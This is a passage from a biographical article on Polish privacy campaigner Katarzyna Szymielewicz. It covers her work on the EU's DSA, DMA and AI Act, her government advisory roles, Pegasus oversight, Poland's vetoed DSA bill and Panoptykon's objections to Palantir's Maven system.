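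Ashoka credits Szymielewicz with bringing three ideas to the Parliament and Commission: a ban on advertising based on surplus behavioural data, interoperability, and a choice between curated and algorithmic feeds. They were not hers alone. EDRi's Brussels office was already discussing interoperability with the Commission in 2019. At Panoptykon, the lawyer Karolina Iwańska, now an EDRi board member, was responsible for DSA advocacy, according to EDRi's *Board* page.

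Interoperability means that users of competing services can communicate with each other, as people with different email providers do. Someone who dislikes Facebook often stays because their friends are there. If a rival could exchange posts and messages with Facebook, they could leave without losing touch, and Facebook would have more reason to treat its users well. In an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Szymielewicz asks whether the two laws could reset the rules for big technology companies without making interoperability compulsory.

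The DMA made interoperability compulsory for messaging but not for social networks. Parliament had wanted to include them, but the final law left that question to a later review. A gatekeeper such as Meta must let smaller messaging services connect to WhatsApp if they ask, starting with texts and files between two people and adding group chats and calls later. Going further would require more services to exchange data, which creates new privacy risks, and it is difficult to keep messages encrypted between apps that different companies control. These are serious objections for a privacy campaigner, and requiring services to connect only when the user chooses would answer only part of them.

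The EU limited targeted advertising instead of banning it. Platforms may not target advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions, and may not show profiled advertisements to users they know to be children. Under the DMA, gatekeepers also need consent before they combine personal data from different services. Before Poland's 2023 election, Szymielewicz told the European AI & Society Fund that under the sensitive-data rule, voters should no longer be targeted by sensitive characteristics, as they quietly had been until the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. But most behavioural advertising to adults remains legal, including much of what her nappy example describes.

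She came closest to getting what she wanted in the rules on recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. Every platform that uses one must explain its main criteria, and the largest must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling. But the profiled feed can still be the default, and most people never change a default. Some users do prefer the personalised feed, as platforms can argue, but keeping it is poor evidence of preference when people have to look for the setting to change it.

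The largest platforms must also assess the risks their design creates and submit to independent audits. Szymielewicz hoped these assessments would separate the harm platforms cause or worsen from what she called "natural patterns in human behaviour". She saw a weakness in having the companies write the first assessment themselves, and asked the Commission to set up a formal advisory channel for civil-society groups that had documented such harms.

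"Consistent enforcement will be everything," she said in the same interview. Amazon and Zalando were already contesting their status as very large platforms, and the EU's General Court dismissed both challenges in 2025. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, but not for anything to do with the recommender system.

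### The AI Act

Szymielewicz's concern about AI grew out of the same worry about inferences that people cannot see or challenge. Her biographies list algorithmic accountability and the explanation of AI-supported decisions among her subjects. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, she concentrated on the police, who she expected would use AI to transcribe speech, search camera footage and recognise faces in real time. She argued that abuse inside such systems would be very hard to detect, so the law had to require transparency and independent oversight "before they become the new normal".

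She was commenting on a judgment that July by the European Court of Human Rights, which found that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom Moscow police had traced with facial recognition after a peaceful protest on the underground. Szymielewicz saw the case as one about freedom of assembly as well as privacy, because people who expect the police to identify them may stay at home. She wanted the AI Act to limit remote surveillance for both policing and national security. Otherwise, she warned, each government would write its own rules, or campaigners would have to fight them in court case by case.

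EDRi's member groups had taken a stricter position. EDRi's *Annual Report* (2021) describes Reclaim Your Face, a coalition campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance that the network helped launch in November 2020. In the 2023 interview, Szymielewicz spoke of legal boundaries and supervision but did not repeat the demand for a ban.

The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, included part of what she had asked for. It prohibits the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, an exemption she had warned against.

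People also gained a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system and seriously affect them. Unlike the Polish rule on credit decisions, this right applies only if the decision-maker used such a system. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority. The Act does not create a right to compensation, and in 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

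In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, due to apply from August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing and credit scoring. It argued that the technical standards were not ready and that companies needed lower costs and more certainty. This argument has some merit, since a small firm can waste a lot of money preparing for requirements that nobody has yet specified. Szymielewicz's 2023 remarks predate the proposal, but the delay conflicted with her main point about timing, because it would have given police forces and banks longer to build AI into their work before the safeguards applied.

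The security argument is harder for her to answer. If a camera network could find an abducted child within an hour, a strict limit on its use might lead to a death, and the police cannot always predict which tool they will need. Szymielewicz answered that the police should use AI within limits set by law and under an independent supervisor.

The AI Act relies on prior approval for facial recognition, a safeguard that depends on how well the supervisor reviews requests. Polish courts were already approving nearly every ordinary surveillance request, and the same could happen with facial recognition requests unless judges get enough information and time to refuse them.

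## Fellowship, advisory posts and present role

### The Ashoka fellowship and other posts

Ashoka elected Szymielewicz a fellow in 2015. Anyone can nominate a candidate. Ashoka's staff research the candidate's work, a senior interviewer from another country questions them about it, and a panel of experienced social entrepreneurs meets them before the international board decides. The selectors look for a new idea that could change a whole field and a person with the drive and integrity to spread it. Fellows who need a living allowance can get one, usually for three years, to work on their idea full-time.

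Ashoka elects individuals, not organisations, so its profiles tend to credit one person with a group's work. It also has to show that each fellow's idea is new. Ashoka calls Szymielewicz the first person in Poland to stand up for citizens' rights in the context of surveillance, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier work of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights.

The fellowship is normally for life, and Ashoka still lists her as a fellow, but the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calls her a "former Ashoka Fellow" in its biography. Most likely, her stipend ended. An older conference biography describes her as "Stipendist and member of Ashoka" ("Stipendist" is German for a stipend recipient), and fellows remain members after their stipends end.

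Szymielewicz is now a senior adviser to the Irish council, which coordinated the IAB Europe complaint. The council's biography of her lists related subjects, including the use of inferred data for targeted advertising. It is unclear when she started or how much time the post takes.

In May 2014 she sat on the boards of Tactical Technology Collective, a Berlin organisation that helps activists understand and use technology safely, and of Amnesty International's Polish section. re:publica also lists her on the board of Web We Want, a campaign for an open internet. Board members of such groups supervise the people who run them, so these seats are better evidence of her standing among campaigners than of what she did. More recent biographies omit the seats, and she had probably given them up by then. She also reportedly advised the Icelandic Modern Media Initiative, a 2010 plan to make Iceland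 a legal haven for journalists, but this is unconfirmed.

Her best-documented honour is the Michał Serzycki Award, which Poland's data protection authority (UODO) gives for educational work on privacy. She and Panoptykon both received it in 2025, along with the Helsinki Foundation and the children's rights campaigner Konrad Ciesiołkiewicz. UODO's *Awards for data protection activities presented* (2025) cites her many years of work on privacy and the "strong, independent organisation" she had built. The authority knows the field well, but it is also an ally that has made some of the same complaints about the Polish secret services.

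| Post or honour | Dates | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's civic advisory board | 2011–2016 | Outside advice on digital policy |
| Board of Tactical Technology Collective | 2014; full dates unknown | Supervising an organisation that supports activists |
| Board of Amnesty International Poland | 2014; full dates unknown | Supervising the Polish section |
| Ashoka Fellow | Since 2015 | Membership of a network of social entrepreneurs |
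| Council for Digital Affairs | January 2024 to at least June 2025 | Expert advice to the digital ministry |
| Michał Serzycki Award | 2025 | Recognition for work on privacy |
| Senior adviser, Irish Council for Civil Liberties | Start date unknown | Advice to a civil-liberties group |

### Advising the government while criticising it

Szymielewicz has twice advised Polish governments while publicly criticising them. She first served on a civic advisory board to the minister responsible for digital affairs, from 2011 to 2016 according to Privacy Conference 2018. Ashoka calls her a "consultant" to the ministry in those years, which makes her board seat sound like an individual commission. Its election profile says she helped design new laws and recommendations, but names none that the ministry adopted because of her.

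She was still on the board in 2015 when she co-wrote the study criticising the labour ministry's scoring of the unemployed. She left in 2016, after Law and Justice had returned to power, but it is not known whether she resigned or the new government replaced her. That same year, Parliament passed the surveillance laws that she later challenged in Strasbourg.

She returned in January 2024, a month after Donald Tusk's coalition took office, as a member of the Council for Digital Affairs, whose experts advise the digital ministry and a government committee on digital policy. The programme of a June 2025 debate still lists her as a member. Ashoka dates her advice to 2024–2025. She may have left since, or Ashoka's summary may simply date from 2025, so it is uncertain whether she is still a member in December 2026.

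In autumn 2024, while on the council, she gave Henning the interview headlined "No change has happened, absolutely none". She was talking about the situation on the Polish border, followed by abortion and LGBTQ rights, rather than surveillance. She named these as the first things people had expected the new government to change. She thought the government had learned from its predecessor that changing the narrative was less risky than changing policy.

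Panoptykon was also trying to find out what surveillance technology the authorities used at the border, but could get almost no information. Szymielewicz knew the fence had cameras, but not what software ran them, how the authorities used drones, or whether they collected biometric data or profiled migrants. She had hoped the AI Act would put such systems on a public register, but had become less sure it would after governments added exemptions late in the negotiations.

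Later in the interview, she criticized Tusk's coalition more directly and specifically over surveillance. In opposition, it had attacked the previous government for using Pegasus, Israeli spyware that can take over a phone. She complained that now that the coalition had the power to change the rules, it was not even implementing the Strasbourg judgment. She did not insist on banning such spyware and thought it could be legal with proper safeguards.

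The safeguard she most wanted was an independent office to investigate the services and hear complaints from citizens. She proposed staffing it with people such as retired judges and former secret service officials, because she thought a parliamentary committee like Germany's could not do the job. The office could help people who cannot prove that anyone has spied on them by checking the files for them. Former officials would know where to look but might be slow to blame old colleagues, which is presumably why she wanted people both sides trusted.

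Campaigners had worked out the proposal in a process that Adam Bodnar hosted when he was ombudsman. By 2024 Bodnar, who had once urged Szymielewicz to found an NGO, was justice minister. "So he knows exactly how this problem should be resolved," she said, adding that he was not doing it and she did not know why.

By then Bodnar had told parliament, in April 2024, that the services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022, and a parliamentary committee was investigating. But these steps concerned the previous government's conduct, while Szymielewicz wanted limits on the present one. Her criticism was fair when she made it. The September 2026 act on court supervision has since addressed part of it, although the reported changes do not include the office she wanted.

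She could not have achieved much here through her advisory seat, because the digital ministry does not run the secret services or write most of the rules for them. The seat gave her access to the officials most likely to agree with her, but other ministries made the decisions she cared most about.

### President of Panoptykon in 2026

Szymielewicz was still president of Panoptykon on 19 November 2026, when WirtualneMedia.pl's *Brzoska ocenił weto prezydenta ws. DSA. "Ustawa zmieniałaby niewiele"* (2026) quoted her under that title. The foundation's undated team page also lists her as advocacy and strategy director.

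In 2024 she told Henning that two lawyers, including her, worked on EU law and two mainly on Polish law. They limited themselves to three issues, which were control of the secret services, the AI Act, and enforcement of the DSA, which for them meant recommender systems. She sometimes almost regretted joining so many European networks, because the foundation had more influence in Poland and knew the language and the media. But she thought many Polish problems began with global companies and mistakes in EU law, so a purely national organisation would miss their causes.

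She has also hosted the foundation's podcast, *Panoptykon 4.0*, since 2019, with Klicki as co-host. The foundation publishes it with TOK FM, a Polish talk radio station, so it can reach people who would never visit a digital-rights website. When she accepted the Serzycki Award, she said that explaining laws to the media and the public was often the hardest part of the foundation's work. She had told Henning that this work mattered because companies had deliberately answered the GDPR with irritating practices so that people would blame the law, and she feared the same would happen to the DSA and the AI Act. The irritation is real, but it is harder to show that companies planned it, since many of them were copying a standard pop-up to avoid fines.

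Ashoka lists her current priorities as "neutralizing manipulative recommender systems" and strengthening the technological sovereignty of Poland and Europe, meaning their ability to run important systems without depending on a foreign company or government.

Recommender systems came first in the 2024 interview as well. Szymielewicz blamed them for much of Poland's political division and compared social media platforms to a casino that always profits from its customers' losses. She was confident that changing what the systems promote could make a massive difference. The evidence is more mixed. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found no measurable effect on polarisation. A later experiment on X found that showing people fewer hostile political posts made them feel slightly warmer towards the other side.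 Together, these results suggest that she is right to care about what a feed promotes, and that letting users switch off personalisation may achieve little on its own. But the effect on X was small, and Polish politicians have many other reasons to divide people.

### The veto of the Polish DSA bill

The DSA applies directly throughout the EU, but each country has to appoint an authority to oversee it and give that authority powers. President Nawrocki, an ally of the right-wing opposition, vetoed Poland's first bill to do this in January 2026. The government then split the bill in two. In September Nawrocki signed the part that made the head of the Office of Electronic Communications (UKE) Poland's digital services coordinator, and it took effect on 6 November.

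He vetoed the other part a week later. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes law on removing harmful online content, warning of "censorship"* (2026), this part would have let the heads of UKE and the broadcasting council order the blocking of violent or threatening content aimed at people because of their race, nationality, religion or politics. At the request of the police or a prosecutor, officials could also have immediately blocked material such as encouragement to commit suicide.

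Nawrocki called this "preventive censorship" and objected that parliament had widened officials' powers late in the process, according to InternetUA's *Президент Польщі ветував законопроєкт про цифрові послуги* (2026). The government replied that he was leaving young people exposed to dangerous content. Both concerns are reasonable, since a video urging teenagers to harm themselves can spread widely while a court considers it, but a power to block political threats quickly needs safeguards against officials who mistake harsh criticism for a threat.

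Scammers often use the face of Rafał Brzoska, the head of the parcel company InPost, to advertise fake investments. Brzoska had said on television that the bill would not solve this problem, and Szymielewicz agreed that it would have done little about it. Panoptykon had proposed an amendment to let the head of UKE act against content that unlawfully used someone's personal data, including their image. Neither chamber of parliament adopted the amendment, and government representatives promised that a separate law would deal with the problem, including deepfakes.

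If a video advertisement showed Brzoska appearing to recommend an investment fund, officials applying the bill as passed might have had to treat it as fraud or identity theft, which Szymielewicz pointed out are harder to prove. With the amendment, Brzoska could have reported that he had never agreed to the use of his face, and the authority could have acted without first establishing who was behind the fund or whether anyone had lost money.

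Brzoska also complained that platforms faced no financial liability. Szymielewicz thought it made sense that the bill contained no fines, because Polish courts and offices can do little to collect them from large technology companies. She pointed to a potentially stronger penalty in the bill, the power to block an entire service that hosted illegal content and ignored orders to remove it. This would be a credible threat against a small website, but a regulator would hesitate to use it against Facebook because it would cut off millions of innocent users, including groups such as SIN.

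She did not say in these comments whether Nawrocki had been right to use his veto. The veto did little damage to her main campaign, because the DSA's rules on recommender systems were already in force and the European Commission is mainly responsible for enforcing them against the largest platforms. The Polish government had asked the Commission in August to fine Meta €250 million over fraudulent advertisements.

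### The army and Palantir

Panoptykon discussed technological sovereignty in an article on the Polish army's dealings with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The defence ministry had signed a letter of intent for the company to train military staff and then introduce a Polish version of its Maven system. Maven combines battlefield data, partly to shorten the time between finding a target and deciding whether to strike it.

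Panoptykon's main objection in *Czy Palantir może szpiegować polskie wojsko*, published on 5 November 2026, is that nobody had checked the system's security. The Internal Security Agency had told the broadcaster TVN24 that it had not produced or received a risk assessment of Palantir or Maven since December 2023, and that neither the defence ministry nor the prime minister's office had asked for one. A senior Palantir executive, Louis Mosley, guaranteed that the customer would control the system. The digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wanted an audit before Poland signed a contract.

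The foundation compared this with Pegasus. In October the parliamentary committee had reported that Poland never fully controlled the spyware. Data left the country, and the manufacturer, NSO Group, could have accessed it, though the committee did not establish whether it had. The Polish services knew of the weakness and used the system anyway. This is a good reason not to rely on a supplier's guarantee, though it does not prove that Maven has the same flaw, since the army could run it differently. An audit would show who can see the data, who can switch the system off and who controls its updates.

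The article's second objection is that Palantir's customers become dependent on it. As an army trains its staff on Maven and connects more equipment to it, replacing it becomes more expensive, and every new customer makes it harder for a Polish or European competitor to emerge. The foundation cites France, Germany and Switzerland as countries that have chosen to move away from the company. But Poland borders both Russia and Ukraine and may not want to wait years for an alternative. The foundation accepts that the army needs strengthening. Its case for an audit is stronger than its case for doing without Palantir, because an audit need not take long and would be useful whichever system Poland bought.

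The article matches the priority Ashoka attributes to Szymielewicz, but it is the foundation's work, and there is no good reason to credit her with it personally.
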